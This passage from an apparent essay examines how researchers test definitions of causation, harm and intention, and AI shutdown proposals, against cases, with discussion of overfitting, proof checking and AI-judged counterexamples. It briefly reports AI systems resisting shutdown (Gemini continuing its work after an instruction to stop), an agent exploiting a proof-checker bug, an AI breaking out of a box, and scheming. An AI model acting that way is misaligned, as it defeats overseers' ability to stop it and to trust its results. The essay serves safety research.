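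The boulder case fails in the same way if we add a variable. Let F be 1 if the boulder is flying at the hiker's head, with F = B, and suppose she gets home unless F is 1 and D is 0. This describes the same events in more detail. Now we can hold F at 1 and suppose the boulder never came loose. She has no warning, doesn't duck, and doesn't get home, so the fall counts as a cause of her getting home. Hitchcock shows the same reversal with a thrown rock that Billy blocks, and points out how unnatural it is to imagine the rock suddenly appearing in mid-air.

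Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* regards this dependence on the model as a feature, because the argument is then about which model describes the situation better. But it also means researchers can correct an unwelcome verdict by changing the definition, adding a variable, or excluding a situation as abnormal. Hitchcock thinks the 2001 definition could have handled the loaded gun if the model had included one more variable, such as whether B's gun fires. Like extra parameters in a curve, this freedom makes agreement with intuition weaker evidence for the definition.

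### Counting the possible cases

In 2010 the philosopher Clark Glymour and colleagues questioned the whole method. They found only about thirteen distinct examples in the literature and compared this with the number of possible models containing three potential causes and one effect, each of which either happens or doesn't.

An equation must give a result for every combination of its inputs. One input has two combinations, so there are 2² = 4 possible equations. With two inputs there are 2⁴ = 16, and with three there are 2⁸ = 256. The effect might depend on none of the three causes (1 way), on one of them (3 × 4 = 12), on two (3 × 16 = 48) or on all three (256), for a total of 317 possibilities.

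The causes can also affect one another, as long as there are no loops. In the next table, an arrow means that one cause is an input to another's equation.

| Arrows among the three causes | Arrangements | Equations for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Two, into different causes | 9 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 144 |
| Two, into the same cause | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| Three | 6 | 4 × 16 = 64 | 384 |
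| All | 25 | | 601 |

Any of the 317 possibilities for the effect can go with any of these 601, so there are 317 × 601 = 190,517 models. If we exclude models with an input that never makes a difference, the two numbers fall to 255 and 199, which leaves 50,745 models. With five possible causes, there are 2³² equations for the effect alone, or more than four billion.

Many of these models differ only in their labels. We can rename the three causes in 6 ways, and we can swap "happens" and "doesn't happen" for any of the four variables, which gives 16 combinations. Each model therefore has at most 96 versions, so at least 529 of the 50,745 differ in more than their labels. That is still about forty times the number of examples in the literature.

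Leaving many cases untested isn't necessarily a serious problem, since a line fitted to six points can predict many others well. It is more serious if larger systems raise new kinds of puzzle. Baumgartner and Glynn (2013), in *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'*, summarise the argument that many interesting features appear only in structures much more complex than the standard examples. If so, a definition that handles the small cases may still fail on larger ones, just as a fitted curve may be wrong outside the range of the points used to fit it.

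Glymour and colleagues imagined five people on a ranch who vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay by the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first person disagrees, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they all go.

If the first person had voted to stay, the majority would have decided and everyone would have stayed. If the second person had voted to stay, the last four would have agreed, and the first person's vote to go would have won anyway. Only the first vote is a cause by the 2015 definition, but all five are causes by the 2001 and 2005 definitions, including the three votes to stay.

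Halpern judges that the first two votes are causes. All three definitions give this verdict if the model includes variables that show which of the three rules decided the result. This seems sensible, but he had to choose the variables, and the voting rule is so strange that it is hard to be confident in the verdict. Collecting larger cases may therefore produce less reliable verdicts as well as new puzzles.

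### Principles that cover many cases

One reply is that researchers can prove results about every model instead of checking the models one at a time. Halpern proves that in any model, a single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three definitions. He also proves that any event that is part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under the other two. These proofs cover all 190,517 models and every larger one, though they don't establish that the verdicts are right.

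A general principle can also rule out many theories at once. Clarke argues that a theory shouldn't reverse a definite verdict about a case when someone adds detail about the steps in between and the conditions that made them possible. In one of his two stories, Jo eats a mint that contains a stimulant and an antidote to it, and falls asleep at midnight. In the other, Anna takes an amber pill and a black pill. Either would put her to sleep, but the amber pill stops the black one from working. In an informal survey, people denied that the mint caused Jo to fall asleep but agreed that the amber pill caused Anna to.

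Clarke shows that both stories can be partial descriptions of the same evening. Jo is Anna, and the mint is the amber pill. The "stimulant" works by blocking the black pill, and the "antidote" is the amber pill's own sedative. A theory that matches people's verdicts on both stories must therefore give a different verdict on one of them when applied to the full description. If Clarke's principle is right, no theory can fit both verdicts, and we don't need to survey more cases to show this. But someone who thinks causation depends on the choice of model can reject the principle.

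Proofs can also show that different definitions are equivalent. The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther proposed seven definitions between 2020 and 2025. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, proves that the latest one gives the same verdicts as one of their 2024 definitions in every model they allow. A version based on what would have happened without the cause, the approach they had wanted to replace, also gives the same verdicts. No example could therefore favour one of these three definitions over the others. Beckers also finds that Andreas and Günther changed their verdicts on several variants of standard examples, although they had often cited the strength of their intuitions about such examples as evidence.

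The other reply is to judge a definition by what people can do with it. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and thinks the most anyone can hope to show is that it is useful. Glymour and colleagues wanted principles like Euclid's axioms, to be judged by whether they help people generalise, infer and control. David Danks, one of those colleagues, suggests studying how the concept helps people, for example to explain and predict. Hitchcock points out that people can use a causal model to predict the effects of an action without any definition of actual causation. The definition is more useful afterwards, when people want to know who was responsible.

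### Harm and intention in AI systems

AI researchers have used actual causation to define harm. By a definition from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, an event harms someone if:

1. the outcome is worse for that person than a default level; and
2. the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

In one test case, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so simply comparing his death with what would have happened without the heart attack implies that the heart attack did him no harm. The 2015 definition of causation lets us hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him. He would then have survived without the heart attack, so under this definition the heart attack harmed him.

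The default level separates harming someone from failing to help them. Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs but keeps them. Robin had no reason to expect them, so the default is having no clubs, and Batman does no harm. If Batman keeps money he might have tipped a waiter, Beckers and colleagues count this as harm in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The equations and utilities can be the same in every version, with only the default changing. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, but it makes these cases weak tests of the definition, because the default can be set to match either verdict.

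The choice of variables also matters. In one case, a self-driving car is about to hit a stationary vehicle and steers into a safety fence instead, injuring its passenger, Bob. His utility is 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle. If the car's only alternative was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and he is right, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about whether the model should include that option and whether it would have worked.

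*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls this kind of definition an appealing starting point for a safety specification, a formal statement of what a system must not do. The boulder problem matters for that use. Suppose a robot orders a rescue boat to a drowning swimmer, but the coastguard hears the order and calls the boat back, and the swimmer drowns. Without the order, no boat would have set out and the swimmer would still have drowned. But if the model has a variable for whether the boat set out, we can hold that fixed and remove the order. Then the coastguard hears nothing, the boat arrives, and the swimmer lives. If the default is survival, the robot strictly harmed the swimmer by trying to help, and a robot required to avoid such harm might not send the boat. Beckers and colleagues say that most of their approach also works with other definitions of causation, so a better definition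 might avoid this problem.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can test from behaviour. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made some other course of action just as good for it. Suppose a weak army holds its ground so that its enemy will think it is strong and not attack. The army loses 1 point by holding its ground and would lose 5 if attacked. If something else guaranteed no attack, the army could retreat and lose nothing, so by this definition it held its ground with the intention of preventing an attack. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a war game like this to illustrate a definition of deception based on intention and belief. Because the definition requires intention, it excludes misleading someone by accident.

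*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes a theorem about this definition of intention. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its action was an actual cause of that outcome. The theorem is only as informative as the definition of actual causation it relies on.

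## What the cases have in common and when passing them is evidence

Most of the proposals so far seemed to pass the cases their designers had in mind, but nearly all of them had problems with a later one. In the table, a repair counts as a new principle rather than a patch if it removes the cause of a whole class of failures.

| Proposal | Who supplied the cases | What broke it | Repair | Did the repair survive fresh cases? |
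|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for shutdown | Its inventor and co-authors, then Holtman | Machines that ignore shutdown; an arm that presses the button | Holtman's penalty (patch); Hudson's option to refuse (new principle) | Penalty: only for harms the new goal measures. Refusal: yes for the arm, no for upkeep of the button |
| Impact measures | Designers, critics, Filan | A robot that keeps people from their food | New baselines (mostly patches) | No: the half-built power plant, the second robot |
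| Off-switch game | Its designers | A toddler at the switch | Weaker assumptions about the person (new theorems) | Partly: a better-informed assistant may ask less often |
| No preference between run lengths | Thornley, then Thorstad | A cleaning robot with a low battery | Count only shutdowns people want (patch) | No: the owner may want the battery to run down |
| Harms's formula for power | Harms and his readers | Ruin scores higher than obedience | Three suggested patches | No: each has a known fault |
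| Honest reporter for the vault | Alignment Research Center | A reporter that imitates people | 197 contest entries, of both kinds | No, for most or all of the 32 winners |
| Shutdown instruction for Gemini | Palisade | Gemini went on with its mathematics | Clearer wording (patch) | Yes, on two other models in nearly the same situation |
| Curve through every point | Measurements | The next measurement | One more term (patch) | No |
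| Definition of knowledge | Philosophers | Smith's ten coins | Extra conditions (mostly patches) | No |
| Definition of actual causation | Philosophers and computer scientists | The loaded gun | 2005 condition (patch); 2015 version (new principle) | Partly: the boulder and the antidote still cause trouble |

The table probably makes the method look worse than it is, because critics choose cases to break a proposal, and people rarely write papers about another case that a rule handled well. Still, the new principles did better than the patches. Hudson's option to refuse, for example, also deals with many ways of blocking shutdown that nobody has thought of.

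Designers also broke their own proposals fairly often. Goldman published the fake barn case, and Pearl helped find the loaded gun case. Holtman found his counterexample while trying to complete a proof, and Harms found his while working on a new toy problem, rather than by going back over the old list of cases.

### Five fresh cases and five familiar ones

Suppose a new proposal has a 5% chance of being sound, meaning that it gives the right result in every situation. Someone tests it on five independent fresh cases, and a flawed proposal would pass each of them half the time. Out of 1,000 such proposals, 50 are sound and pass all five. Of the 950 flawed ones, about one in 32 passes all five by luck, which makes about 30. So 50 of the 80 that pass are sound:

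P(sound | five passes) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.63

Now suppose the designers had kept changing each proposal until it passed the same five cases. All 1,000 would pass, and the chance that any one of them is sound would still be 5%. In practice the chance might be slightly higher, because some unsound proposals can't be changed enough to pass.

The 63% also depends on what kind of fresh cases they are.

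| Five passes on | Chance that the proposal is sound |
|---|---|
| Fresh, independent cases that a flawed proposal passes half the time | 63% |
| The same, but one verdict in 20 is wrong | 57% |
| Fresh cases that all test the same weakness | 10% |
| Fresh cases that a flawed proposal passes 90% of the time | 8% |
| Cases that shaped the design | 5% |

New cases can therefore be almost as uninformative as old ones. Nearly every impact measure makes the robot avoid the vase, so another case like it belongs in the 8% row, and it would take 33 such cases to reach 63%. A few wrong verdicts matter much less, as long as nobody patches the proposal to fit them.

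### Where the comparison with curve fitting breaks down

A statistician expects a good curve to miss some points, because the measurements contain errors. But the calculation in an alignment case can be as certain as a proof. In the example with two sets of values, Harms's formula gives ruin a score of 1 and obedience a score of 0.5 by simple arithmetic. Nobody disputes the verdict on ruining the world, so it would be absurd to keep the formula just because it is simple and fits the other stories. Weinberg's advice to prefer simpler theories when the data are noisy better suits the swing voter's breakfast, where the verdict is in doubt.

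Another difference is that Akaike's score estimates how well a curve will predict on average, while a safety claim is usually about every situation. Powers distinguishes moral laws, which have to be right even in strange cases, from moral models, which can be useful even if they get some of those cases wrong. Biologists, for example, have a very good model of cell membranes but may have no laws without exceptions. A model of right and wrong that failed once in a thousand cases would be a great success in ethics, but "this agent never resists shutdown" is more like a law. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) calls such claims Π₁, a term from logic for statements about every member of an endless list in which each member can be checked. No number of passes proves a statement of this kind.

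The third difference is that an agent's search for high scores can lead it to the plans its rule misjudges, whereas measurements aren't selected for being where a curve is wrong. Suppose a rule misjudges one plan in a thousand, and those plans score highest because they leave out some costly precaution. Someone who tests ten random plans has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An agent that considers 100 random plans and takes the best has about a 10% chance of choosing a bad one. If it considers 10,000, the chance is over 99.99%. The rule hasn't changed, but the agent's choices no longer resemble the random plans in the test. A pass is better evidence if the tester chose the case the way the agent would, by looking for high scores.

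All three differences are reasons to be stricter than a statistician would be. The warning about patches still applies, because high stakes don't make a rule adjusted to fit ten cases any more likely to be right about the eleventh.

### Outsiders and recorded predictions

The simplest way to get a fresh case is to ask someone who didn't help design the proposal. The Alignment Research Center did this when it wrote new counterexamples to other people's contest entries. But outsiders who have read the same papers may think of the same sort of case, and then passing five of their cases is little more evidence than passing one.

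A program can also serve as the outsider. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search automatically for categories of request that lead a language model to violate a written description of its character. They argue that fixed tests miss rare failures and that searching for single prompts turns up text real users are unlikely to type. A category is general enough to come up in ordinary use, and it gives the designer a class of failures to explain instead of one example to patch.

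Recording a prediction in advance also keeps designers from deciding what counts as failure after seeing what the rule does. A designer who sees an agent serve apricots can easily find reasons why apricots were right. Shutdown research is partly protected from this mistake because later proposals can be tested against requirements published in 2015. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* still uses a similar, shorter list. Even these requirements are open to dispute, and Thorstad objects to the ban on causing shutdown.

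It is hard for designers to hold back imagined cases for testing their own rules, because they have already thought of any case they write a prediction about. An outsider could keep a set of cases, with the verdicts and the reasons for them, sealed until the designer had published the rule. This would take very little effort, though each case could be used only once.

### Letting a machine search small worlds

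Harms's mistake lasted seventeen months, but a very small program could have found it. With two possible sets of values and two possible orders, the AI can face four situations. If it can serve pizza, serve cake or ruin everything in each, it has 3⁴ = 81 policies. Scoring all of them shows that only the ruinous policy reaches 1. The program would have to include ruin among the options, though, which is easy to forget.

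Programs can now do much more than this for actual causation. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) reported that brute force worked only on models with fewer than 30 variables, and turned the question into a logic problem that existing software could solve. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents the first algorithm that provably finds every actual cause of an event in any model without loops. A researcher could run it on all 190,517 small models that Glymour's argument is about.

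Nobody has intuitions about 190,517 stories, so the program couldn't show that its answers were right. But it could search, without any human judgments, for pairs of models in which an extra variable reverses the answer, as happens with the boulder.

A failure in a small world refutes a general claim, provided the claim was meant to cover such worlds. A pass is weaker evidence, because the small world may lack what some failures require, such as a second robot to build, a button to tamper with or a person to persuade. Still, an exhaustive search of a small world rules out every failure that can occur in it, which a list of stories cannot do.

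### Machine-checked proofs

The usual program for checking proofs by computer is Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a machine can verify each step. As *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out, Lean certifies that the statement in the file is a theorem. It does not check whether the statement means what its author intended.

*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes the ten days an AI agent and a mathematician spent on a machine-checked theorem in mathematical physics. They meant to assume that certain functions were infinitely smooth, but the symbol they used stood for a stronger condition. Sébastien Gouëzel, a maintainer of Lean's mathematics library, noticed this as soon as they announced the result, in the only line he had checked. The correction was easy and made the theorem stronger. He also suggested proving that something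 satisfies all twelve of the theorem's assumptions, since otherwise the theorem could be true but apply to nothing. Anyone who publishes a safety theorem could likewise prove that its assumptions can be satisfied.

*AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that passed several rounds of an AI's own checks. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposing bigger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. So the method of cases is still useful in formal work, for testing a statement before anyone tries to prove it. *Lean Atlas* (2026) offers a tool that reduces how much people have to read by showing the definitions that can change a theorem's meaning and omitting those that matter only to its proof.

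A definition in Nayebi's 2025 preprint needs this kind of reading. The preprint counts the off switch as working in a given situation if waiting and then receiving an "off" from the human leads to an "agent-off" state. But it defines the agent-off states as all those that result from the agent switching itself off or from waiting and receiving an "off". Taken literally, this means that the switch works in every situation, even after someone has cut the wire, and a proof checker would accept the definition. Nayebi surely meant something narrower, since the preprint also calls these states "absorbing", which suggests that the agent stays off.

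The assumptions need the same attention. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches a theorem that people will never create a dangerously capable AI whose goal is to be shut down. The one-sentence argument is that some weaker AI would already have broken out of an inner box and pressed the shutdown button, and people would have stopped there. One assumption is that people will immediately stop building stronger AI at that point. All the doubt about the plan is in assumptions like this, and Lean can't check whether they are true.

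The proof checker can be wrong too. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* reports that Lean's developers recently fixed a bug that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and then three more found through AI testing. An OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of these to prove a contradiction. Such bugs matter most when the proof is written by an AI with a reason to cheat. If the author is honest, a wrong definition seems a more likely problem.

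### Leaving a doubtful verdict alone

A designer can also decline to patch. Suppose a proposal passes four fresh cases with firm verdicts, which raises its chance of being sound from 5% to about 46%. It then fails a fifth case, whose verdict has only a 70% chance of being right. The proposal's chance of being sound falls to about 34%, which is still much higher than the original 5%. Patching it to fit the fifth verdict would produce a new rule with a 30% chance of a built-in mistake.

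Weinberg observes that philosophers often admit their theory gets a few cases wrong but maintain that it is still the best fit overall, even though they have no agreed way of scoring the errors. He doubts that anyone in the profession has ever said that the other side had the better trade-off. The remedy seems to be to mark verdicts as firm or doubtful before knowing which proposals they would count against.

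A philosopher can leave an odd case unresolved, but an AI agent that meets it has to do something. Designers could leave the verdict open and have the agent stop and ask, if they can describe the case well enough for the agent to recognise it.

### Research that people can only argue about

These safeguards take effort, and there may not be enough alignment researchers to apply them. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether AI systems could do the work, and thinks the main difficulty may be judging the results.

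Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some fields have a number to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. In ordinary science the questions are fuzzier, but experiments and mathematics usually settle them in the end. Philosophy, futurism and some political debates have neither kind of check, so people argue and come to a view but never get to see the answer. He calls this conceptual research, and finds the human record of evaluating it "pretty weak" because disagreements are so common and last so long. Some alignment research is conceptual, including the criticism of proposals that nobody can test yet.

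This matters for automation because developers need to tell good work from bad to make an AI better at a task. If they can't, the AI may learn to produce arguments that please them. Human colleagues also disagree, but Carlsmith notes that we usually have good evidence that a colleague is at least trying to do good research. It's harder to get that evidence about an AI.

Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic. He expects that AI systems could first automate the experimental part of alignment research, then use it to test ways of supervising the rest. In August 2026 Anthropic reported progress on the first step. AI agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour that benchmarks can measure. Their best method for reducing deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that success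 may require a lot of research that experiments and formal methods can't easily check.

Testing a formal proposal against cases is partly mathematical and partly conceptual. Working out what the rule makes an agent do is mathematics, which AI systems are now extremely good at. Deciding whether that behaviour is acceptable is conceptual. This division also helps if the AI is untrustworthy. A hostile AI could withhold the best counterexample, but it would struggle to fake one, because people can check the derivation.

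### AI systems that write and judge counterexamples

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models attack and repair definitions of 20 everyday concepts, such as "friend" and "to lie". One copy of a model invented a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the process repeated for up to 50 rounds. An early definition of a game was "an activity done for fun", and one model produced the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player, who is playing a game without having fun. All five human judges accepted this counterexample.

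The later rounds look like overfitting. In the 50-round chains, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average and turned into lists of special cases, although the instructions forbade merely listing exceptions. Their accuracy, as rated by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, stopped improving after the second round. By its count, the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%, so most later repairs answered invalid ones.

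Even these figures are probably too generous. On a sample of 60 counterexamples, Opus accepted 60% and the human judges accepted 32% on average. When Opus accepted one, a human judge rejected it slightly more than half the time. The human judges also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether a mother who says "You left the milk out again" is accusing her child. Nobody has run the same chains with human players. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

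*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a model misjudging an objection. The argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 rated this objection 0.9 out of 1. Three experts rated it between 0 and 0.05, because the first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. Letting the 2025 models reason for longer made little difference to their ratings.

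Models have improved since then. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper and colleagues (2026) combine tests of judging arguments, holding consistent beliefs and reasoning about decisions. By 10 August the best model, Claude Opus 5, had scored 73.6. Cooper and colleagues put the highest realistic score at about 91. The test of judging arguments has the most weight. According to Epoch AI, a model's score on this test is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, times 100, and the ceiling is about 85 because experts disagree. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start approaching that ceiling in about a year. They can also have one model write a new objection and show a second model how experts rated earlier objections to the same text before it rates the new one.

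People are starting to build tools on these abilities. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that develops arguments and objections on philosophical questions about AI research. It records each argument's premises and how they are supposed to support the conclusion, and it uses Lean to check the arguments that someone has formalised. A record like this would make it easier to see which verdicts a proposal depends on and which of them came first.

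Some people think that better conceptual reasoning in AI models would be dangerous. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, the LessWrong writer williawa (2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that they don't scheme, or secretly work against their developers, in large part because they are weak at this kind of reasoning. Supporters of research to improve it accept that the research could speed up scheming but expect it to help safety more than it hurts. The dispute matters less when searching for counterexamples to a formal rule, because much of that work is calculation.
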